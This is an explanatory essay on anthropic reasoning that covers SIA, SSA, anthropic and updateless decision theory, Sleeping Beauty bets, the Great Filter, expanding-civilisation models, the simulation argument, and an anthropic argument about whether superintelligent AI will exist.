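In the presumptuous philosopher problem, Armstrong supposes that the smaller universe contains one such philosopher and the larger one contains a trillion trillion. Each can bet that the universe is the larger one, winning £1 if they are right and losing a stake if they are wrong. The two theories about the universe's size have equal priors.

A selfish philosopher knows that his copies will bet as he does, but he doesn't care about their winnings. He stands to win £1 or lose his stake with equal probability, so he will risk up to £1. A total utilitarian weighs a trillion trillion wins against one loss, so he will risk up to a trillion trillion pounds. He can agree with the physicists about how likely each theory is and still make this bet, because so many people win if it succeeds. Armstrong finds this no stranger than any other case in which a huge payoff outweighs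 a tiny probability, though this comparison may not reassure people who already find those cases strange.

The even odds also depend on the kind of selfishness. Armstrong describes the philosopher only as "selfish", but by his own classification a physically selfish philosopher acts as if he accepted SIA. He would also accept the enormous odds, because he gives no weight to a small universe that contains somebody else instead of him.

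The doomsday bet involves two independent events, X and Y, each with probability p. If X happens, humanity survives and there will be Ω humans in total. Otherwise there will be only ω. Y has no bearing on survival. A person must choose between a coupon that pays £1 on X and one that pays £1 on Y. A total utilitarian doesn't mind which she gets. An average utilitarian divides each pound by the number of people who ever live:

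Value of the X coupon = p/Ω

Value of the Y coupon = p × [p/Ω + (1 − p)/ω]

With Olum's totals of 200 trillion and 200 billion and a 95% chance of survival, the Y coupon is worth about 51 times as much as the X coupon (0.95 + 0.05 × 1,000), although the two are equally likely to pay.

In *The Doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory* (2017), Armstrong considers what an onlooker would conclude from such choices after mistaking this person for a total utilitarian. The onlooker would infer that she gives survival a probability of (p/Ω) / [p/Ω + (1 − p)/ω]. With these numbers that is about 2%, leaving 98% for early extinction, the same figure that SSA produced from the same prior. But she actually believes that humanity has a 95% chance of survival. She prefers the Y coupon because it can pay out when the population is small, and a pound then raises the average a thousand times as much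 as it would in the large population.

This is why Armstrong regards doomsday as a quirk of average utilitarian values. An earlier post, *Doomsday argument for Anthropic Decision Theory*, gives a supporting example that needs no anthropic reasoning. Each generation can either consume a resource or invest it so that the next generation, if it exists, gets r times as much. Suppose the next generation exists with probability 0.9, r is 1.2, and each new generation raises the number of humans who have ever lived by 10%. A total utilitarian invests, because the expected return is 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. An average utilitarian must also divide by 1.1, which gives 0.98, so she consumes. The two agree about every probability, although the average utilitarian seems to fear the future more.

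Armstrong concludes that there is no increased risk of extinction. But ADT uses non-anthropic probabilities by definition, so it could hardly have led to any other conclusion. A follower of SSA can accept all the arithmetic about coupons and still think that humanity is probably doomed. The example does show that someone can reject the doomsday argument and still bet exactly as a believer would.

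### Updateless decision theory

Armstrong calls ADT the anthropic version of a more general theory, updateless decision theory (UDT). Wei Dai first described UDT, though not yet under that name, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong. Dai imagines a program, S, that must choose an output given an input, X, containing all its memories and observations. He treats the universe as a larger program that runs S, perhaps in many places, and S may be unsure which of several such programs is the real one. For each possible output, S works out how all of these universes would unfold if it gave that output on input X. It weights the results by the universes' prior probabilities and picks the best output. This choice determines the output of every copy of S that receives X, and of any other program logically bound to give the same answer.

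S never revises its probabilities in light of X, whereas an ordinary reasoner would rule out the worlds in which X doesn't occur. S can usually ignore those worlds too, because its answer to X makes no difference there. The exceptions are worlds in which X never occurs but the outcome depends on what S *would* do if X occurred.

Dai's example is counterfactual mugging, a problem Vladimir Nesov had introduced that March. A reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $100. On tails, it gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads. Followers of CDT and EDT refuse to pay, although LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that both would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand to pay. A follower of UDT pays because a policy of paying gains $4,950 on average.

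Where ordinary updating is useful, the best policy gives the same results. In another of Dai's examples, S predicts the colour of balls drawn from an urn that holds five red and five white, and earns a score for accuracy. Its best policy is to report, as a Bayesian would, the share of red among the balls that remain, which is 1/2 at first and 4/9 if the first ball is red.

Dai's first version of UDT chooses an output for one input at a time. This can fail when two copies with different inputs need to do different things, because neither can be sure which role the other will take. Dai's 2010 revision chooses outputs for all inputs together. In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, McAllister (2011) describes an agent that calculates the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs, picks the best mapping, and then looks up the output for whatever it observes.

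UDT gives Armstrong's result for the coupon. The same program runs once on heads and twice on tails, always with the same input, so a Beauty who adds up her gains should buy the coupon at any price below £2/3. She doesn't need to ask which day it is, and *Another attempt to explain UDT* sums up Dai's idea by saying that she can act as if there were no fact of the matter.

In the comments on his 2017 post, Armstrong agrees that ADT is just "a fragment of UDT applied to anthropic problems". He had hoped that its simple principles would draw anthropics researchers to UDT. Seven philosophy journals rejected the paper. He says reviewers either thought it unimportant or disliked replacing probabilities with decisions.

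### Counting the copies twice

Combining SIA with EDT produced the odd price of £0.80 in the first table. SIA doubles the weight of tails because Beauty wakes twice, and EDT then doubles the winnings for the same reason. At 70p, she expects to gain about 17p. But over many runs she loses 70p on each heads and makes 60p on each tails, an average loss of 5p per run.

In 2010, R. Briggs devised a Dutch book that turns this into a certain loss. On Sunday, Beauty accepts a bet that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails. At each awakening, she can take another bet that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. Using SIA and EDT, she counts the $6 from both tails awakenings, values the second bet at −19 × 1/3 + 12 × 2/3, a gain of about $1.67, and takes it. She loses $2 overall whether the coin lands heads or tails.

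The double counting can happen even when the number of observers is fixed. Paul Christiano imagines asking a calculator that is right 99% of the time about a mathematical statement you think is equally likely to be true or false. It reports that the statement is true. In a vast universe, many copies of you are asking identical calculators. If you care about all of them, you first become 99% confident in the statement, then also weigh the bet by the number of copies seeing this report, which is 99 times higher if the statement is true than if it is false. You end up betting at odds of about 9,800 to 1, when 99 to 1 seems plainly right.

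Most people who accept these examples give up either EDT or the anthropic update. DiGiovanni (2024), in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, keeps both. He argues that if Beauty can commit on Sunday, she will commit to taking only the first bet, and nobody can exploit her. If she can't, the first bet is already in the past by the time she wakes. She now has reason to think tails more likely, and on tails her choice determines two bets. DiGiovanni sees no mistake in taking account of both facts, even though she would have planned otherwise on Sunday, because she is no longer deciding from Sunday's point of view.

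He adds that refusing to update can also lead to bad bets. Suppose God picks one of ten people at random and tosses a coin. On heads, only that person gets a red jacket, and on tails all ten do. Everyone in red can accept a bet that wins $5 on heads and loses $1 on tails. Before the jackets appear, each person can expect to lose an average of 25 cents from a policy of accepting. But a selfish person who doesn't update on seeing her own red jacket still gives heads a probability of 1/2, so she expects to gain $2 and accepts. So the remedy for double counting works only for people who care about their copies and are sure the copies will choose as they do.

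DiGiovanni's main complaint is that people adjust their beliefs to suit their decision theory. Someone unsure whether to follow CDT or EDT would have to be correspondingly unsure whether to update, and a selfish person would have to hold different beliefs about the coin from an altruist with the same evidence. He can think of no other subject where beliefs should depend on values. In *How to not do decision theory backwards* (2026), he extends the complaint to choosing a theory because it gives the verdicts we already like. He argues that a strong feeling that Beauty should refuse the second bet may help us find a reason for refusing, but the feeling is not itself a reason.

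This is a reasonable defence of Beauty's beliefs, but it makes the combination hard to recommend as a guide to action. One of DiGiovanni's commenters describes a worse case. A $10 lottery ticket has a 1% chance of winning $100 for charity. The buyer resolves that if she wins, she will make a thousand copies of herself in her present state of mind. Under SIA, her odds of winning become 1,001 × 0.01 to 0.99, a probability of about 91%, so the ticket looks well worth buying. DiGiovanni grants that this kind of "managing the anthropic news" is counterintuitive, but considers it no different in kind from other odd behaviour that followers of EDT already accept.

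In another exchange under the post, a commenter argues that agents who can rewrite themselves would often have reason to become updateless, so eventually almost nobody would make anthropic updates. The commenter finds it strange that the correct way to reason would be so rare. DiGiovanni replies that those agents are bound by commitments their earlier selves made, and that he has made none.

The dispute shows that ADT leaves out questions that don't bear on a decision. When asked in 2017 for the probability of being one copy rather than another, Armstrong replied, "what do you need to know this for?" That is a fair question to ask a gambler, but a physicist choosing between two cosmologies may just want to know which is true. Armstrong has since given probabilities a larger role. In *Solving the Doomsday argument*, he describes the rival anthropic theories as correct answers to different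 questions, one of which is how many people like me there are in each universe.

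## What the rules imply about the Great Filter, AI and simulations

SIA cancels the original doomsday argument, but it leads to a new one when combined with the apparent absence of aliens. We see no sign that any civilisation has spread from any of the vast number of other stars. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson inferred that something makes a given star very unlikely to produce a civilisation that expands through space, and he called it the Great Filter. It might consist of the origin of life, the evolution of intelligence, self-destruction, the difficulty of travelling between stars, or several of these together. Our own prospects depend on how much of the filter is still ahead of us.

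In its simplest form, the filter is a product of two chances:

Chance that a star produces an expanding civilisation = chance of reaching our stage × chance of expanding from there

The empty sky shows only that the chance of life reaching our stage, multiplied by the chance of it then expanding into space, is small. A late filter means the chance of expanding is small. Without SIA, there is no strong reason to expect a late filter, because estimates of how often life begins span more than 200 orders of magnitude, so the chance of reaching our stage could be small enough to explain the empty sky by itself.

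### Why SIA puts the filter ahead

In *SIA doomsday* (2010), Katja Grace argued that SIA rules out this comfortable explanation. Hanson's blog post *Very Bad News* describes her diagram of three possible worlds, each with three planets. The filter comes before life in one world, before intelligence in another, and before space colonisation in the last. One planet reaches our stage in each of the two early-filter worlds, and all three do in the late-filter world. You know that you are on one of these five planets, so the probability of a late filter under SIA is 3/5. Hanson drastically raised his estimate of existential risk and became much more supportive of building refuges.

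Only one person can have your birth rank, but we don't know how many civilisations have reached our stage, and a late filter allows more of them to reach it than an early one does.

*The Simulation Hypothesis undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* (2021), which Mark Xu wrote from interviews with Carl Shulman, assumes that the chance of reaching our stage multiplied by the chance of expanding from it is about one in 10 billion. It spreads the prior for the chance of reaching our stage evenly over the ten orders of magnitude from one in 10 billion to 1, so each gets 10%. SIA gives each order of magnitude ten times the weight of the one below, because ten times as many civilisations reach our stage. The top one, from 0.1 to 1, ends up with about 90%. If the true value lies there, the chance of expanding from our stage is below one in a billion. Averaged over all the possibilities,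 our chance of expanding falls from about 4% to about two in a billion.

*Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* objects that we know much more than our stage of development. We also know that we are on Earth, and there is only one Earth nearby however many other civilisations there are. The objection was later withdrawn because of the following example. Suppose there are four planets, and life arises on only one of them if the filter is early but on all four if it is late. Earth then has a one in four chance of having life if the filter is early and is certain to have it if the filter is late, so finding yourself on Earth favours the late filter by four to one. Neal's full non-indexical conditioning works in the same way, and Grace found that it also increases the expected size of the filter ahead.

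SSA often favors a late filter too. A late filter means fewer observers at later stages, so observers like us make up a larger share of the total. But Grace's thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), found that SSA gives different results for some parameters, while the other two rules reliably raise the estimated risk of extinction.

A harder objection is that SIA favours any world with many civilisations at our stage *today*, including one where life started late everywhere, nothing filters it out, and the galaxy is about to fill up. That world is improbable, but because it is possible, the three-world diagram is not enough on its own. The size of the effect depends on the prior probabilities of all such histories, so the argument needs an explicit model.

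### Models of expanding civilisations

The physicist S. Jay Olson and the philosopher Toby Ord present a model of expanding civilisations in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (2021). In their model, civilisations at our stage appear at random places in the universe at an unknown rate γ. A fraction q of them expand, all at the same speed v, and no new civilisation can arise in territory that an older one has filled. The share of space still empty today is exp(−γqv³s), where s is a constant that depends on the history of the universe. Multiplying this share by γ gives the relative number of civilisations in our position.

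Nobody knows γ to within many orders of magnitude, so Olson and Ord spread belief evenly over its logarithm. Summing over all its values then gives a simple result:

SIA weight of (q, v) = prior × 1/(qv³)

Rare or slow expansion leaves more room for civilisations like ours to appear. Suppose you hear two equally convincing lectures, one implying that expansion could never be much faster than a tenth of the speed of light and the other that it could reach nine-tenths. SIA favours the slower speed by 729 (9³) to 1, so you should be 99.9% sure of it. Olson and Ord think people alive today could test this reasoning, because it predicts that Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send a spacecraft at a fifth of the speed of light, should run into frustrating and unforeseen difficulties. Easy success would count heavily against their reasoning, but difficulties would support it only weakly, because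 ambitious space projects run into them anyway.

Searching the sky and finding nobody weakens the prediction, because a universe with many slow expanders should contain some that we can see. If a search could have found a tenth of the expanding civilisations whose light has reached us, their formula lowers the 99.9% to about 88%. A search that could have found half lowers it to about 63%, and a perfect search returns it to the original 50%. They don't estimate how many of these civilisations we should have detected with existing telescopes.

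No search result changes the estimate of q, the chance that a civilisation like ours expands. Under SIA, someone who was evenly divided between 10% and 1% should be about 91% confident of the lower figure. Only our own expansion would undo this shift, and by then the estimate would be no help to us. If q is the chance of surviving multiplied by the chance that survivors expand, and our beliefs about the two are independent, SIA lowers our estimates of both, so we cannot assume that civilisations merely choose to stay at home. SIA raises the probability only of dangers that every civilisation faces, not of those peculiar to humanity.

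Tristan Cook's 2022 model adds detail about how intelligence evolves and which planets can support it, and compares the anthropic theories. Cook uses three priors, "bullish", "balanced" and "bearish", which differ in how common civilisations are expected to be. The table shows how confident we should be, under each prior, that we are alone in the observable universe. ADT chooses actions without anthropic probabilities, so its rows show the confidence a person should act as if they had.

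| | Bullish | Balanced | Bearish |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| SSA, with civilisations at our stage as the reference class | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| ADT, total utilitarian | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| ADT, average utilitarian | 70% | 89% | 94% |

The bullish prior itself gives only a 20% chance that we are alone, so the choice of rule matters more here than the choice of prior. The SSA figures, however, are sensitive to whether advanced life can arise on planets around red dwarfs, stars that live far longer than the Sun. If it can, most civilisations should arise in the distant future, and we are strangely early unless expanding civilisations fill space and prevent the later ones. Someone who accepts SSA and is certain that these planets are habitable should therefore expect expanding aliens after all.

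A total utilitarian using ADT acts much like a follower of SIA on questions about aliens, as Armstrong's classification would suggest, but not on questions about humanity's own future. In the simulated world that best fits our observations under SIA, about 2.5% of civilisations at our stage go on to expand. In Cook's example of a world that a total utilitarian should bet on, about 90% do. Cook assumes that the utilitarian's choices matter in proportion to the space her civilisation will eventually control, so civilisations that never expand don't affect her calculation. In Olson and Ord's formula, she multiplies the weight 1/q by q, her chance of being in a civilisation that expands, which removes the pessimism about q.

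### A late filter is not a forecast of AI catastrophe

An AI that destroyed its makers might then spread through space and be as conspicuous as any other expanding civilisation, so a late filter is not necessarily a warning about AI. In Olson and Ord's model, a planet that produces such an AI counts as a success because something from it expanded. SIA therefore makes this kind of catastrophe less probable, along with human expansion through space. This would hold even if the AI spread at near-light speed, because although few observers would see it coming, no new civilisation would arise in the regions it had already reached.

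In a footnote to *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) report a further conclusion of Grace's. AI should make interstellar travel easier, so SIA and the empty sky together count against AI powerful enough to travel between the stars. A late filter fits better with a disaster that leaves nothing able to expand, such as a war that ends civilisation or an AI that kills its makers and then breaks down. There could also be a late filter without a disaster, if interstellar travel is impractical.

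### Simulated observers

All of this assumes that observers in our situation live on real planets. Bostrom's simulation argument (2003) questions that assumption. It concludes that at least one of these is true:

- Humanity will very probably die out before it becomes "posthuman", with vastly greater technological powers.
- Posthuman civilisations almost never run many simulations of people like their ancestors.
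- We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

If the first two propositions are false, simulated people with experiences like ours vastly outnumber unsimulated ones, and we have no way to tell which we are. The argument does not establish which of the three is true. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* gives Bostrom's own probability for the simulation hypothesis as about 20%.

There is much less doubt under SIA. In a post, Xu supposes that an expanding civilisation would simulate a trillion times as many observers in our apparent situation, per galaxy, as would exist unsimulated if there were a late filter. SIA then favours expansion with simulations over a late filter by a trillion to one. Even someone who initially gave only a one in a million chance that such simulations are possible, conscious and common would end up about a million to one in favour. Xu adds that anyone who accepts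 this style of reasoning about the filter can hardly reject it about simulations. Xu does not endorse SIA, however, and recommends something closer to ADT.

SIA now favours a universe in which expanding civilisations occupy nearly all the available resources and use some of them for simulations. About one such civilisation in each region that a civilisation could reach is enough to do this, since more would add few observers. SIA therefore doesn't strongly favour either common or rare late filters in the unsimulated world.

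A commenter on the post replied that this runs together four questions, which SIA answers differently:

| Question | SIA's answer |
|---|---|
| Are we in a simulation? | Almost certainly |
| If we are, does the unsimulated world have a large late filter? | Not necessarily |
| If we are not, does our world have a large late filter? | Yes |
| If we are, will our simulated civilisation fail to reach the stars? | Probably |

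The last answer rests on cost. Simulating a civilisation that spans many stars takes far more computing power than simulating an early one, so most simulations probably stop early. A small example shows why the late filter returns if we assume that we are not simulated. Take two worlds with equal priors:

| | Late filter | Expansion with simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Unsimulated civilisations like ours | 1,000 | 1 |
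| Simulated civilisations like ours | 0 | 10¹⁵ |
| Probability under SIA | about one in a trillion | almost 100% |
| Probability under SIA, if we are not simulated | 99.9% | 0.1% |

If we assume that we are unsimulated, the 10¹⁵ simulated civilisations drop out of the calculation, leaving odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a late filter. Simulations therefore do not refute Grace's argument about an unsimulated Earth, but under SIA they make it very improbable that we live on one.

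Another commenter thought that we should still act as if we were not simulated, because our choices would have far greater consequences in that case. This is reasonable, but the same reasoning also makes a late filter matter less to our decisions. In the example, none of the thousand filtered civilisations can affect the distant future, while the single civilisation in the other world shapes all of it. Someone who cares mainly about that future should act as if she belonged to the civilisation that expands.

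### Does our evolution show that intelligence is easy to produce?

Shulman and Bostrom examined an argument by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers that engineers should be able to produce human intelligence, since blind evolution did. The selection effect that Bostrom illustrated with the fishing net complicates this argument, because we would find ourselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produced it.

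A follower of SIA can dismiss this possibility almost without evidence. If intelligence evolves on most planets with life, there are about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us as in the hard case. Even if ordinary evidence favoured the hard case by a trillion trillion to one, they should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it is false. SIA favours easier evolution only up to a point, because if intelligence evolved very quickly and reliably, few civilisations would appear as late as ours did, 4.5 billion years after their planet formed. Simulations also allow evolution to be somewhat harder, as long as enough civilisations expand to claim most of the resources.

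Under SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, the fact that we evolved is no evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, but the details of how we evolved can be informative. Any step necessary for our existence must have occurred in our ancestry, but it did not have to occur in other lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses developed memory, visual communication and tool use separately. Crows and elephants also evolved impressive intelligence independently. This is good evidence that evolving fairly complex minds from simple nervous systems is not extraordinarily hard. It leaves open whether nervous systems themselves were a fluke, since they evolved only once, and whether an octopus's kind of intelligence could ever have evolved into ours.

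Timing is also evidence of how many hard steps evolution had to pass. If people each have an hour to pick several locks by trial and error and we hear only about those who finish, a lock that usually takes a hundred hours will seem to take about as long as one that usually takes a million years, because anyone who took longer failed. The time left at the end also tends to be about as long as the time spent on each hard lock. Earth has used roughly 4.4 billion of its 5.5 billion habitable years. If evolution had to pass n hard steps in sequence, the chance that a successful planet finishes this early is about 0.8ⁿ. That is 21% for seven steps and about 1% for twenty, so there were probably only a few. More than one hard step is also very unlikely to have occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

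A few hard steps can still make intelligence extremely rare, and Brandon Carter, who devised the doomsday argument, argued that it probably is. Before looking at the evidence, we have no reason to expect evolution to need about as long to produce intelligence as a planet stays habitable, rather than far less time or far more. If it usually needed far less, we should have appeared much earlier, so it most likely needs far more. SSA therefore supports the view that intelligence may be rare but the difficult part probably came before complex brains.

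Shulman and Bostrom also considered rerunning evolution on a computer. They estimated that simulating a billion years of nervous systems in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, while the fastest supercomputer of the time could perform about 10¹⁶. Even a century of progress at the usual rate would not provide enough computing power without large gains in efficiency.

AI progress has since made this debate mostly irrelevant to predicting AI. By 2026 engineers had trained neural networks to do expert-level work in mathematics and programming, without repeating evolution. We can now judge how far AI can go from these systems, and the evidence from octopuses adds little. But the success of these systems does not show that intelligence evolves easily. They learned largely from human writing, which is a product of evolved minds, and a civilisation that existed only through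 astronomical luck could have built them in the same way. The disagreement between SIA and SSA about other planets is therefore still open.

### An argument that superintelligence will never exist

Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, uses a version of SSA to argue that we should think it less likely that superintelligent AIs will ever exist. If they will one day have most of the conscious experience in the universe, it is odd that we find ourselves with small human minds.

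Animals are an obvious problem for the argument, because humans are a tiny minority of the conscious creatures on Earth and a random observer would almost certainly not be human. Pereira responds by weighting each observer-moment by the size of the mind that has it, much as most of the Earth's surface is water although there are more countries than oceans. Human minds are much larger than those of mice, so this could make human experience typical. The weighting also makes superintelligent minds count for far more than ours. Pereira suggests that a measure of consciousness such as integrated information theory's might supply the weights, but admits that we do not yet know whether humans outweigh the other animals.

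An example with invented numbers shows how strong the argument is. Suppose there is a 90% prior probability that superintelligent AIs will exist, and that they would have a million times as much experience as all humans. If we ignore animals and aliens, human experience is a million times more typical without the AIs, so the probability that they will exist falls to about one in 110,000. If we include animals, and they have a thousand times as much experience as humans, human experience is unusual either way. It is then only about a thousand times more typical without the AIs, and the probability that they will exist falls to about 0.9%.

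This is the doomsday argument with large minds in place of future people, and it has the same weaknesses. Under SIA, the probability that the AIs exist stays at 90%, because their existence does not change the amount of experience like ours. It also stays at 90% under SSA if the reference class contains only humans. Pereira's reference class of all conscious beings is a natural choice for someone wondering why she is human at all, but the conclusion depends on it.

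A more damaging problem, even for those who accept that reference class, is that the argument counts only against conscious AIs. Pereira considers John Searle's argument that digital computers cannot be conscious, and replies that blind symbol manipulation seems no worse a basis for consciousness than the blind firing of neurons. That may be right, but the argument needs near certainty that superintelligent AIs would be conscious. If there is an even chance that they would be, the prior is 45% for conscious AIs, 45% for unconscious ones and 10% for none. Dividing the first figure by a million and rescaling the three to sum to 100% lowers the probability that superintelligent AIs will exist only from 90% to about 82%. Pereira claims only that the argument should reduce our confidence, and in this case it does, but its main effect is to make us nearly certain that the AIs would not be conscious.
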